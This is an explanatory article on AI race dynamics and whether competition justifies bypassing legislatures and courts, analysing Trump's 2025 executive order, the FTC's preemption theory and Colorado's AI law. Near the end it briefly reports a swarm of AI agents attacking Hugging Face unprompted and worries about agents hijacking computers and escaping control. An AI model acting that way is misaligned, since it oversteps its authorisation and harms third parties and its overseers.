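# Race dynamics in AI governance and whether competitive pressure justifies bypassing democratic institutions

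## The argument and the terms it uses

In AI policy, race dynamics are situations in which each company or government takes more risk or moves faster because it expects its rivals to do the same. Governments and companies also argue that this competition leaves too little time for ordinary law-making, and some of them conclude that someone other than a legislature must act first. President Donald Trump made this argument in Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed on 11 December 2025. He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He wanted Congress to help create a single national standard, but wrote that "until such a national standard exists", his administration had to act by itself against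 the state AI laws it considered most onerous.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot create or repeal a statute, so Trump could not use one to strike out a state law. He told agencies to challenge the laws in court and to attach conditions to federal money. In this debate, "bypassing" means making or removing binding rules, or getting the same effect by pressure, without the legislative authority or judicial review that the law ordinarily requires. Whether steps like Trump's bypass a legislature depends on their details.

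### Frontier models and their developers

Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer builds one by training a very large neural network on enormous amounts of text, code and images, adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) over months of computation. It then trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and either sells access to it or publishes the weights. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the main Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Computing costs keep the number of developers small, so a president or a trade body can reach most of the industry by dealing with a handful of executives.

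Which models count as "most capable" changes over time, and nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. Legislators therefore tend to use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

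### Who makes, applies and reviews the law

Congress is the federal legislature of the United States. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, which the president then signs or vetoes. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Each of the fifty states has its own legislature and governor, and state law stands unless it conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal law. Lawyers use the term "preemption" when federal law displaces state law.

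The executive (the president and the federal agencies) carries out the statutes. Congress often writes a statute in general terms and gives an agency authority (delegated power) to settle the details within stated limits. Without such authority or a power that the Constitution gives the office directly, a president can instruct federal officials but cannot bind companies or states. Courts decide whether statutes comply with the Constitution and whether executive acts have a legal basis. They rule only when someone with a stake in the matter brings a case, often after the government has acted.

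In the European Union, the executive, called the European Commission, proposes nearly all laws. A proposal usually becomes law only if both the European Parliament, whose members citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, agree to it. They can delegate limited powers to the Commission to fill in details. The Court of Justice can annul acts of the Union's institutions and answers national courts' questions about European law. The EU's AI Act was passed through this process. *The 30-Day problem*, a short essay by Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, describes the Act as a form of advance clearance because it sorts AI systems into risk categories with fixed requirements, so officials need not approve each use. The Commission needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council to loosen the Act's main obligations.

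### Three contests under one name

"The AI race" can mean any of three contests. One is between companies, which compete for customers, investors, staff and technical leadership. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, meant this one when he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" that makes the risks of AI more acute. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and added that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

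States also compete, for economic and military advantage, and in American politics this nearly always means the United States against China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the United States could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

The contest between regulators gets less attention. A government may hurry to write rules before others do, hoping that companies and other countries will adopt them, or it may loosen its rules to attract or keep companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has described the United States, the European Union and China as rival "digital empires" that compete to set the world's rules for the digital economy. Washington and the states compete in a similar way within the United States. Colorado Politics' *Trump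 AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026), an opinion article, describes the central question as who will write the rules and on what terms. It says that state governments, federal agencies and foreign governments will each proceed separately if Congress does nothing.

Politicians and companies often run the three together. The Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", which links the size of an industry to national dominance and rule-making. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, trace this habit to the mid-2010s. They say industry advocates have since invoked an arms race with China to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill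 on AI accountability.

A federal statute that bound every American developer equally would ease competition between American companies, because none of them could gain an advantage by skipping a precaution that the statute required. The same statute might hurt the United States against China if it slowed American developers but not Chinese ones. Strong competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore not evidence of how close China is. Nor does the fear that China will take the lead justify, by itself, preferring federal rules to California's.

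### Speed and early standards

Two arguments take the AI race as their premise but lead to opposite policies. The argument for speed is that laws that slow AI development should be set aside so that one's own side wins. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a critical article by a law professor at Peking University, calls this argument "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes it as the belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk reduction oversight could bring.

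Trump is the argument's most prominent advocate. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he posted on 21 September 2026, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans subject to Chinese-controlled AI. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has applied the reasoning to weapons and military systems, telling his department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment (some mismatch between what a model does and what its users intend). Homeland Security News Wire collects both statements, along with similar ones from Senator Ted Cruz and technology lobbyists. Companies have used the same language. Abiri notes that OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake America by 2030, and that Google wrote that policy decisions would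 settle the outcome of a global competition.

Much of this advocacy goes through the ordinary legislative process. In 2025 the lobbyists wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Trump signed his executive order five months later.

Advocates of early standards, by contrast, want rules, and they want an executive or a company to set them now because they think legislatures will act too late. In June 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of frontier models before their release. In September, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on safety policies and audits, with six technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes both. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National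 Intelligence, to lead a task force on AI. Clayton expects governance to grow out of dialogue, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Within a year, the administration has thus argued both against the states' rules and for arrangements of its own.

Anthropic is the clearest case among companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation and lists steps his company had already taken without any law requiring them. One step was to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

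These companies do not claim, though, that they should replace legislatures. Amodei presents the voluntary steps as a beginning that a statute should complete. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that addressing AI risks "cannot wait for action in Washington", but the company supports state law in the meantime and opposes preemption unless Congress passes something at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must determine the rules. The companies mostly act on the argument rather than state it. They set standards for themselves while the legislature is still at work, and those standards are the only ones in force on the points that no law covers.

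Both arguments make the same claim about procedure, that the proper lawmaker will be too late and somebody else must decide. Their advocates mean slightly different things by "late". Those who want standards complain that legislatures have done too little. Those who want speed say the same of Congress but complain that the states have done too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

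### Five premises

The shared argument has five premises.

1. There is a race whose outcome matters greatly.
2. Early action fixes the result, including the rules.
3. Legislatures and courts cannot act in time.
4. An executive or a company can act in time and well enough.
5. The gain exceeds the cost of going round ordinary procedure.

The conclusion is that an executive or a company may go ahead without the legislature or the courts. Advocates of speed and advocates of early standards fill in the premises differently.

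| Premise | Argument for speed | Argument for early standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The race matters | A rival state may take the lead | Competition pushes developers into dangerous haste |
| 2. Early action fixes the result | The leader keeps its lead and writes the world's standards | The first rules persist, because changing them later is costly |
| 3. Legislatures and courts are too slow | Congress will not displace state laws soon enough | Congress will not regulate before dangerous models arrive |
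| 4. Someone else can do it | A president can hold the state laws back without serious harm | A president or the companies can write sound standards |
| 5. The gain is worth it | The lead is worth more than the protections and the say that citizens lose | Earlier protection is worth more than that say |

The conclusion does not follow if any one premise is removed. If the outcome of the race matters little, a two-year delay in Congress does little harm. If the outcome matters but early action does not determine it, because rivals catch up within months or later governments can easily rewrite early rules, a slow legislature can still act in time.

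The premise that legislatures are slow is probably the one people state most often. It supports a bypass only if legislatures are unable to act in time. If they usually take too long but could act faster, that is a reason to hurry them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, observed that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He still asked for binding federal law, with mandatory testing of the largest models and a government power to block their release. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, welcomed neither delay nor rule by California, and he too called on Congress to take the lead. Slowness can even count against federal action. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*,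 reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when objecting to a proposed three-year limit on state laws.

A president or a company must also judge well, not just act quickly. If early action locks in the result, it locks in a bad result as firmly as a good one. So the more an advocate relies on the second premise, the better the judgement that the fourth premise has to guarantee.

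The remaining question is whether the gain from a bypass outweighs the harm, and the answer depends largely on the alternative, which is seldom inaction. The article in Colorado Politics concedes that Congress cannot write technical requirements fast enough for frontier models. It proposes that Congress set principles by statute and direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop the tests and standards. Enow likewise suggests standing expert bodies that decide quickly within limits set by elected representatives. Where such delegation is possible, the gain from a bypass is only the time it saves over delegation, minus any loss in quality.

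Abiri finds three assumptions in the case for deregulation: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. The assumption about a lasting lead is part of the second premise above. The other two bear on the fifth, since an executive gains nothing by setting aside a law that wasn't slowing anyone down. His list doesn't include the premises about who can act in time, which the case for deregulation doesn't need because a legislature can deregulate too. An advocate who wants a president to deregulate alone also has to defend those premises.

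Doubt about a premise lowers the expected gain from a bypass, even if it does not refute the argument. Let *p* be the probability that the first four premises all hold, *V* the value of a bypass over the best lawful alternative if they do, and *C* the harm done by the bypass itself. The fifth premise then requires at least that *pV* be greater than *C*. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, gets a *p* of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and must discount the promised gain by more than half. The bypass does the harm *C* whether or not the premises hold, and if the executive sets a bad rule, that rule does further harm. Very large stakes can still outweigh these harms, so it matters how much a lead in AI is worth.

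## What it means to bypass a legislature or a court

The harm a bypass does depends on how far officials depart from ordinary procedure. The scale below runs from the mildest conduct to the most serious.

1. A legislature can pass a statute in a hurry. Colorado's lawmakers introduced a replacement for the state's main AI law on 1 May 2026, and both chambers passed it within eight days, by 57 votes to 6 and 34 to 1, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026).
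2. An official can use delegated power within its limits. The new Colorado statute told the state's attorney general to write detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and his department adopted them on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, they list the factors, such as cost and possible harm to the consumer, that bear on when a company must offer human review of an automated decision.
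3. An agency can stretch an old statute to a new purpose. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed to treat a ban on deceptive business practices dating from 1938 as a reason why some state AI laws have no force.
4. An official can use informal pressure to get what he or she could not order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook insurers' other offences if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
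5. The executive can pursue what the legislature has refused. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, five years after Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it.
6. The executive can defy a court. In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend a prisoner's right to have a judge review his detention. President Abraham Lincoln's officers went on holding the prisoner.

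Haste alone is not a bypass. Colorado's elected legislators voted on the replacement, the governor could have vetoed it, and anyone it harms can challenge it in court. A hurried statute may be careless, but it is still made by the people with the authority to make it. Using delegated power isn't a bypass either, because the legislature chose to delegate it, set its limits and can take it back, and a court can annul a rule that exceeds those limits. So if a statute required an expert agency to set and update tests for frontier models, the agency could act quickly without bypassing the legislature or the courts.

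Of the other four kinds of conduct, defying a court is always a bypass and the rest sometimes are. An agency that stretches a statute bypasses the legislature if its reading is wrong, because no legislature gave it the power it claims. Often nobody can be sure until a court rules, and by then the agency may already have got what it wanted. Pressure counts as a bypass when an official uses a threat to obtain something he or she has no authority to demand. A warning that the government will enforce a valid law does not count. Neither does a safety rule that a company adopts for itself, unless officials extracted it with such a threat.

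Executive action is hardest to classify when it follows a legislature's rejection of a bill with the same goal. The rejection leaves the law as it was, including any powers the executive already had. A president who pursues the goal with those powers has not bypassed the legislature, but he has if his action requires the power it declined to give him. American courts have a standard way of deciding whether it does.

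### Truman's steel mills and Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. President Truman believed that a halt in steel production would endanger American troops, so he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills and keep them running. No statute gave him that power. He could have sought a court order delaying the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but he did not. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

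Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that Truman had been making law, which is the job of Congress. Later judges have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he argued that a president's power varies with what Congress has done.

The president's power is greatest when he acts with the express or implied authority of Congress, because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. He can lose in court only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power. When Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, he has only his own powers, and whether he may act depends on the circumstances. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight". In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), one such case, the Court upheld the suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. Congress had not authorised the suspension,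 but it had long accepted settlements of this sort.

A president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He can then succeed only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict. This occasionally happens, as in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), where the Court let the president disregard a statute about passports because it found that he alone may recognise foreign governments.

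Jackson thought presidential power was at its lowest ebb in the steel seizure because Congress had already passed three statutes on government seizure of property and Truman had followed none of them. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who also voted against Truman, gave more weight to Congress's 1947 decision to leave a seizure power out of the Taft-Hartley Act. This difference matters for AI because Congress has rejected a ban on state AI laws but has not passed a general statute on who may regulate AI. That record looks closer to silence on Jackson's reasoning and closer to a refusal on Frankfurter's.

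The Supreme Court has also applied the categories to a president who tried to override state law. President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum instructing state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling about Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that the memorandum could not displace Texas's rules of criminal procedure, because neither a treaty nor a statute gave Bush the power to do so. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but not a president's policy, however urgent.

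### The moratorium and the order that followed it

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Under the Senate's version, a state would have had to hold back its AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate struck out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

Trump's order of that December instructs four parts of the government and asks for a legislative proposal. These measures have quite different legal footings, but they also depend closely on one another, as the text published by the White House shows.

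Lawsuits have the firmest basis. Trump told the Attorney General to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Congress has by statute put the Attorney General in charge of federal litigation, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join certain equal protection suits after certifying that they are important. A president who directs such suits acts with Congress's authority if the government has a proper legal claim. One of the weaker claims Trump listed is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond the state's borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though nearly all the producers it affected were outside the state.

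Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Her successor, Todd Blanche, merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force by a memorandum of 13 October. The new body took over its open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, and has a much wider job that includes criminal misuse of AI by foreign states and fraudsters. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that it will still coordinate the department's own civil suits over AI, so the campaign against state laws can continue.

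The threat to federal money is much harder to defend. Trump told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, by 11 March 2026. States on the list would lose money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. They would lose only the "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. Trump also told the department to explain in its notice how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens the broadband programme, although the department had not yet studied whether it does.

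Congress may attach conditions to federal grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the money. An agency can add its own conditions only where a statute lets it. Trump acknowledged this by limiting the ban to what federal law allows, but such a phrase does not necessarily make an order lawful. In a 2017 order with similar wording, he threatened to withhold grants from cities that would not help with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court ruled against him in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), relying on *Youngstown* and noting that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected bills to the same effect.

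The parallel with AI is close, since the Senate had rejected a link between broadband money and state AI laws five months before Trump tried to create one. Unless the 2021 statute already allows the condition, this part of the order would be a bypass, because it pursues what the legislature refused and needs power that the legislature withheld. A vote in one chamber is not a law, and some senators may have disliked the length of the ban rather than the idea. Those are fair reasons not to treat the vote as a prohibition, but the president would still need legal authority to impose the condition.

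The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state laws. Its 90-day period began only when the Commerce Department published its list, which the broadband ban also depends on. The commission's governing statute concerns communication by wire and radio, so using it to set disclosure duties for AI developers would be another strained reading of existing law.

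Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the federal effort to override state AI laws on 29 November and listed three main attempts in the past year: the executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement. It does not mention a published Commerce list or a communications standard. The framework, which the White House released on 20 March, was an ordinary request to Congress and did not bypass any institution.

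### The FTC's theory of preemption

Trump also instructed the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The agency missed the 90-day deadline and published a proposal on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote.

The FTC's preemption theory starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Consumers expect an AI system to pursue the objectives they ask for. A company that distorts the system's answers towards an undisclosed aim, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State* (2026) explains. A state law that makes a company distort the answers would then require it to break federal law. In its announcement, the FTC concluded that such a law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict,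 and gave Colorado's AI Act as an example.

Courts do accept implied preemption. Federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC would have difficulty showing such a conflict because deception depends on what a company tells its customers. A company that openly said it had adjusted its system to avoid discrimination would be hard to accuse of hiding the adjustment, and it could obey both laws. The privacy group EPIC (2026) also objected in its comments that obeying laws passed to protect consumers is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, agreed that the agency cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place. *FTC's AI Policy Statement No Substitute for Rulemaking*, by the think tank TechFreedom, objects to the agency's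 method.

A policy statement is not binding. In it, an agency explains how it reads a statute and whom it might sue, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who sent comments to the FTC, told News From The States that the statement's real effect would be "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". EFF reached a similar view and warned that such a vague statement, issued on a president's instruction, invites jawboning of AI companies. If developers cannot tell which answers officials will call distorted, they have a reason to produce answers that officials like.

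The statement was still a proposal on 29 November. Colorado had repealed the statement's main example, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, nearly seven weeks before the statement appeared.

### How Colorado changed its law

Colorado's original statute, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at a school. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems every year and run a programme to manage the risks.

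xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was to take effect. It brought six constitutional claims, including one that the law would force it to make its Grok model express the state's opinions on matters such as racial justice, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The federal government asked to join on 24 April, which Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported was its first intervention in a case against state regulation of AI.

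The Justice Department (2026) based its claim on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that a company can prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups only by treating people differently by race or sex, and it objected to the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity. A senior official, Brett Shumate, added that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers to innovation". But the AI race played no part in the constitutional claim, which a judge could have decided without taking a view about China.

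No judge decided the dispute. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered a pause that xAI and Colorado's attorney general had requested together, though some accounts say that the court blocked the law. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, xAI would ask for an injunction (a court order stopping enforcement) within 28 days after the state adopted final rules, and the attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on that request. The state gave up little by agreeing, since the attorney general's office had already decided not to enforce the law before its rules were ready.

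Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements it dropped, including the duty of care, the annual assessments and the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. Companies must instead tell people when AI materially influences an important decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human review the decision. The legislature removed the duty to prevent discrimination after federal officials had attacked it.

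The chronology only partly supports Tech Times's claim that the suits helped end the old law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction (2)* (2026) reported that Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes since the day he signed the original. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, and Polis convened a group to rewrite it that autumn, before Trump's order. In March 2026, before either suit, he released a draft that dropped the bias audits. Brianna Titone, a legislator who co-sponsored the original law, told GovTech that the xAI suit "really doesn't have any relevance" to the new bill, though a sponsor has an obvious reason not to say that she gave in to a lawsuit.

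Trump's order, which named Colorado's law, came before the March draft and may have helped those who wanted a weaker statute. The public record doesn't show what the legislature would have passed without the order. Most likely, Colorado had already begun to back away from its law, and federal pressure contributed to the retreat.

The case is still open. The April order also bars the attorney general from enforcing the replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, until the court rules on a request by xAI for an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) noted on 27 November that xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request, though it might not. Counting from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December.

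### Lawsuits that judges decide and threats that they do not

Defenders of the order have a strong case about the lawsuits. A president who sues a state is asking a court to decide the question, not bypassing it. If the state law violates the Constitution, the legislature had no authority to pass it, and the suit protects a higher law that the public also made. If the state law is valid, the federal government loses and the law stands.

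The federal government's support for a company does not settle a case. Minnesota banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, and the free speech question remains undecided. A federal court in California also refused xAI's request to suspend that state's law on disclosing training data, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

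Together with Colorado's, these cases also support the best objection to the order, which is that a threat can change state law without anyone having to prove the law invalid. xAI failed to stop the state laws in the two cases where judges ruled on its requests, but Colorado's law disappeared without a ruling. A state that expects to win in court may still give way if it values the money it could lose in the meantime more than the law.

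This worry has a basis in the wording of the order, in which Trump told every federal agency to consider whether it could make discretionary grants conditional on a state's AI laws. A state could lose its grant over any law that the task force has "challenged", so filing a suit could be enough, before a judge had heard the case. A state that already had such a law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it. A governor might then suspend by contract a statute that only the state legislature can repeal. The defence that judges decide fails here, because the pressure would work before any judge had ruled. Agencies would still need authority from Congress to impose such conditions, and the order only directs them to find out whether they have it.

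The evidence that these threats have stopped states from legislating is mixed. After Trump signed the order, Minnesota passed its ban and Connecticut passed a broad AI law. States may still be choosing narrower subjects to avoid a fight. One commentator in News From The States expects them to do so by focusing more on deepfakes and children's safety and less on discrimination. Any such effect would be hard to measure even if it were large, because bills that are never introduced leave no record.

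Each part of the order therefore has to be judged separately. The suits are not a bypass. The broadband condition is a bypass unless Congress has already authorised it, and the same is true of the wider grant conditions if agencies adopt them. The FTC's proposal stretches a statute and, while it remains a proposal, works mainly through pressure. Colorado's rewrite was an ordinary act of an elected legislature, whatever part federal threats played.

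### When Congress overrides the states

How much a measure takes away from the states is a separate question from whether the right body adopted it. A federal statute that wiped out every state AI law would override far more elected legislators than Trump's order has, but it would not be a bypass. The Constitution lets Congress displace state law within the subjects it may regulate, both chambers would have to vote for the text, and courts could review it. The 2025 moratorium would have met these conditions had it passed, even though it would have bound the states for ten years and the order by itself repeals nothing.

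Opponents of the executive order accept the distinction. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, has contested each of the administration's attempts at preemption since December 2025. Keith reported that Butler nonetheless told a panel in December 2026 that "the role of Congress is to lead on this issue". Butler wants a federal law that matches the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who speaks for the technology companies in the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one harmonised national approach. Both accept that Congress may legislate, though they disagree about what it should enact.

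Congress has limits too. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting. It held that Congress may regulate private parties but may not order states to pass or not to pass laws. A ban on state AI laws, with no federal rule for companies in its place, would invite a challenge on that ground. If a court struck down the ban, Congress would have exceeded its powers, but this would not count as a bypass under the definition, because Congress acted in public and by vote, and a court corrected it. If Congress also closed the courts to such challenges, the ban would count as a bypass, because it would have legislative authority but no judicial review.

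A new statute could also change the legal position of the executive's campaign. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's authors is rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws (floor preemption). If Congress passed a clause protecting stronger state laws, it would no longer be silent about them. A president who then withheld money from states to get rid of those laws would be acting against an enacted statute, as Truman was in 1952.

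## Whether there is a race and what a lead is worth

Dario Amodei makes the strongest case that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He thinks companies in democracies should slow down to work on safety, but only as far as their lead over China allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. He expects projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to run risks of losing control of AI that American companies try to prevent. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he wrote, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

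On this view, a Chinese lead is bad whether or not Chinese developers can control what they build. Losing control of a powerful system could cause damage well beyond China, and keeping control would give a one-party state a weapon. Recursive self-improvement would also make a short lead more valuable, since the country with the better model could use it to build the next one sooner. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic added that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

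American officials under both recent presidents have held similar views. Amodei said he agreed with Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". David Sacks concluded from his estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China partly because it believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level abilities in all areas, would dominate irreversibly.

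### From a better model to more power

Bauschard accepts that the United States has to keep up with China, but objects that people seldom say what they mean by a lead. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problems while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that can attack American infrastructure when American systems can neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

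An army with a better AI model still needs minerals, factories, energy and engineers to build drones and other equipment, and units that know how to use it. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of a few months militarily almost meaningless, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares AI to electricity, which changed armies over decades, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. But it acknowledges that AI could be different if recursive self-improvement speeds up both development and adoption.

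These replies weaken Amodei's drone example more than his wider argument. A model that can break into computer networks needs no new factories, and its owner can use it as soon as it is ready. Amodei gives a better example in the same essay, where he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. So a lead of a few months could matter a good deal in cyber conflict, even if it hardly changes how many drones either side can field.

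A lead only delays the danger. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* pointed out that Chinese models will reach worrying levels of capability even if they stay six to nine months behind. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and observers expect a Chinese equivalent within months. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses such a model can find.

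Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but assumes it will obey whichever state leads. The criticism is not quite fair, because Amodei does count loss of control among the dangers of a Chinese lead. The harder question is whether American developers are much safer than Chinese ones. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If the case for an American lead rests on American caution, removing the rules that require caution weakens that case.

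A very large lead might itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

### Whether China wants the same thing

Chinese leaders treat AI as a contest. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that a top official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and that President Xi Jinping has said it will determine whether China can compete globally. These statements make it hard to claim that the race is pure invention.

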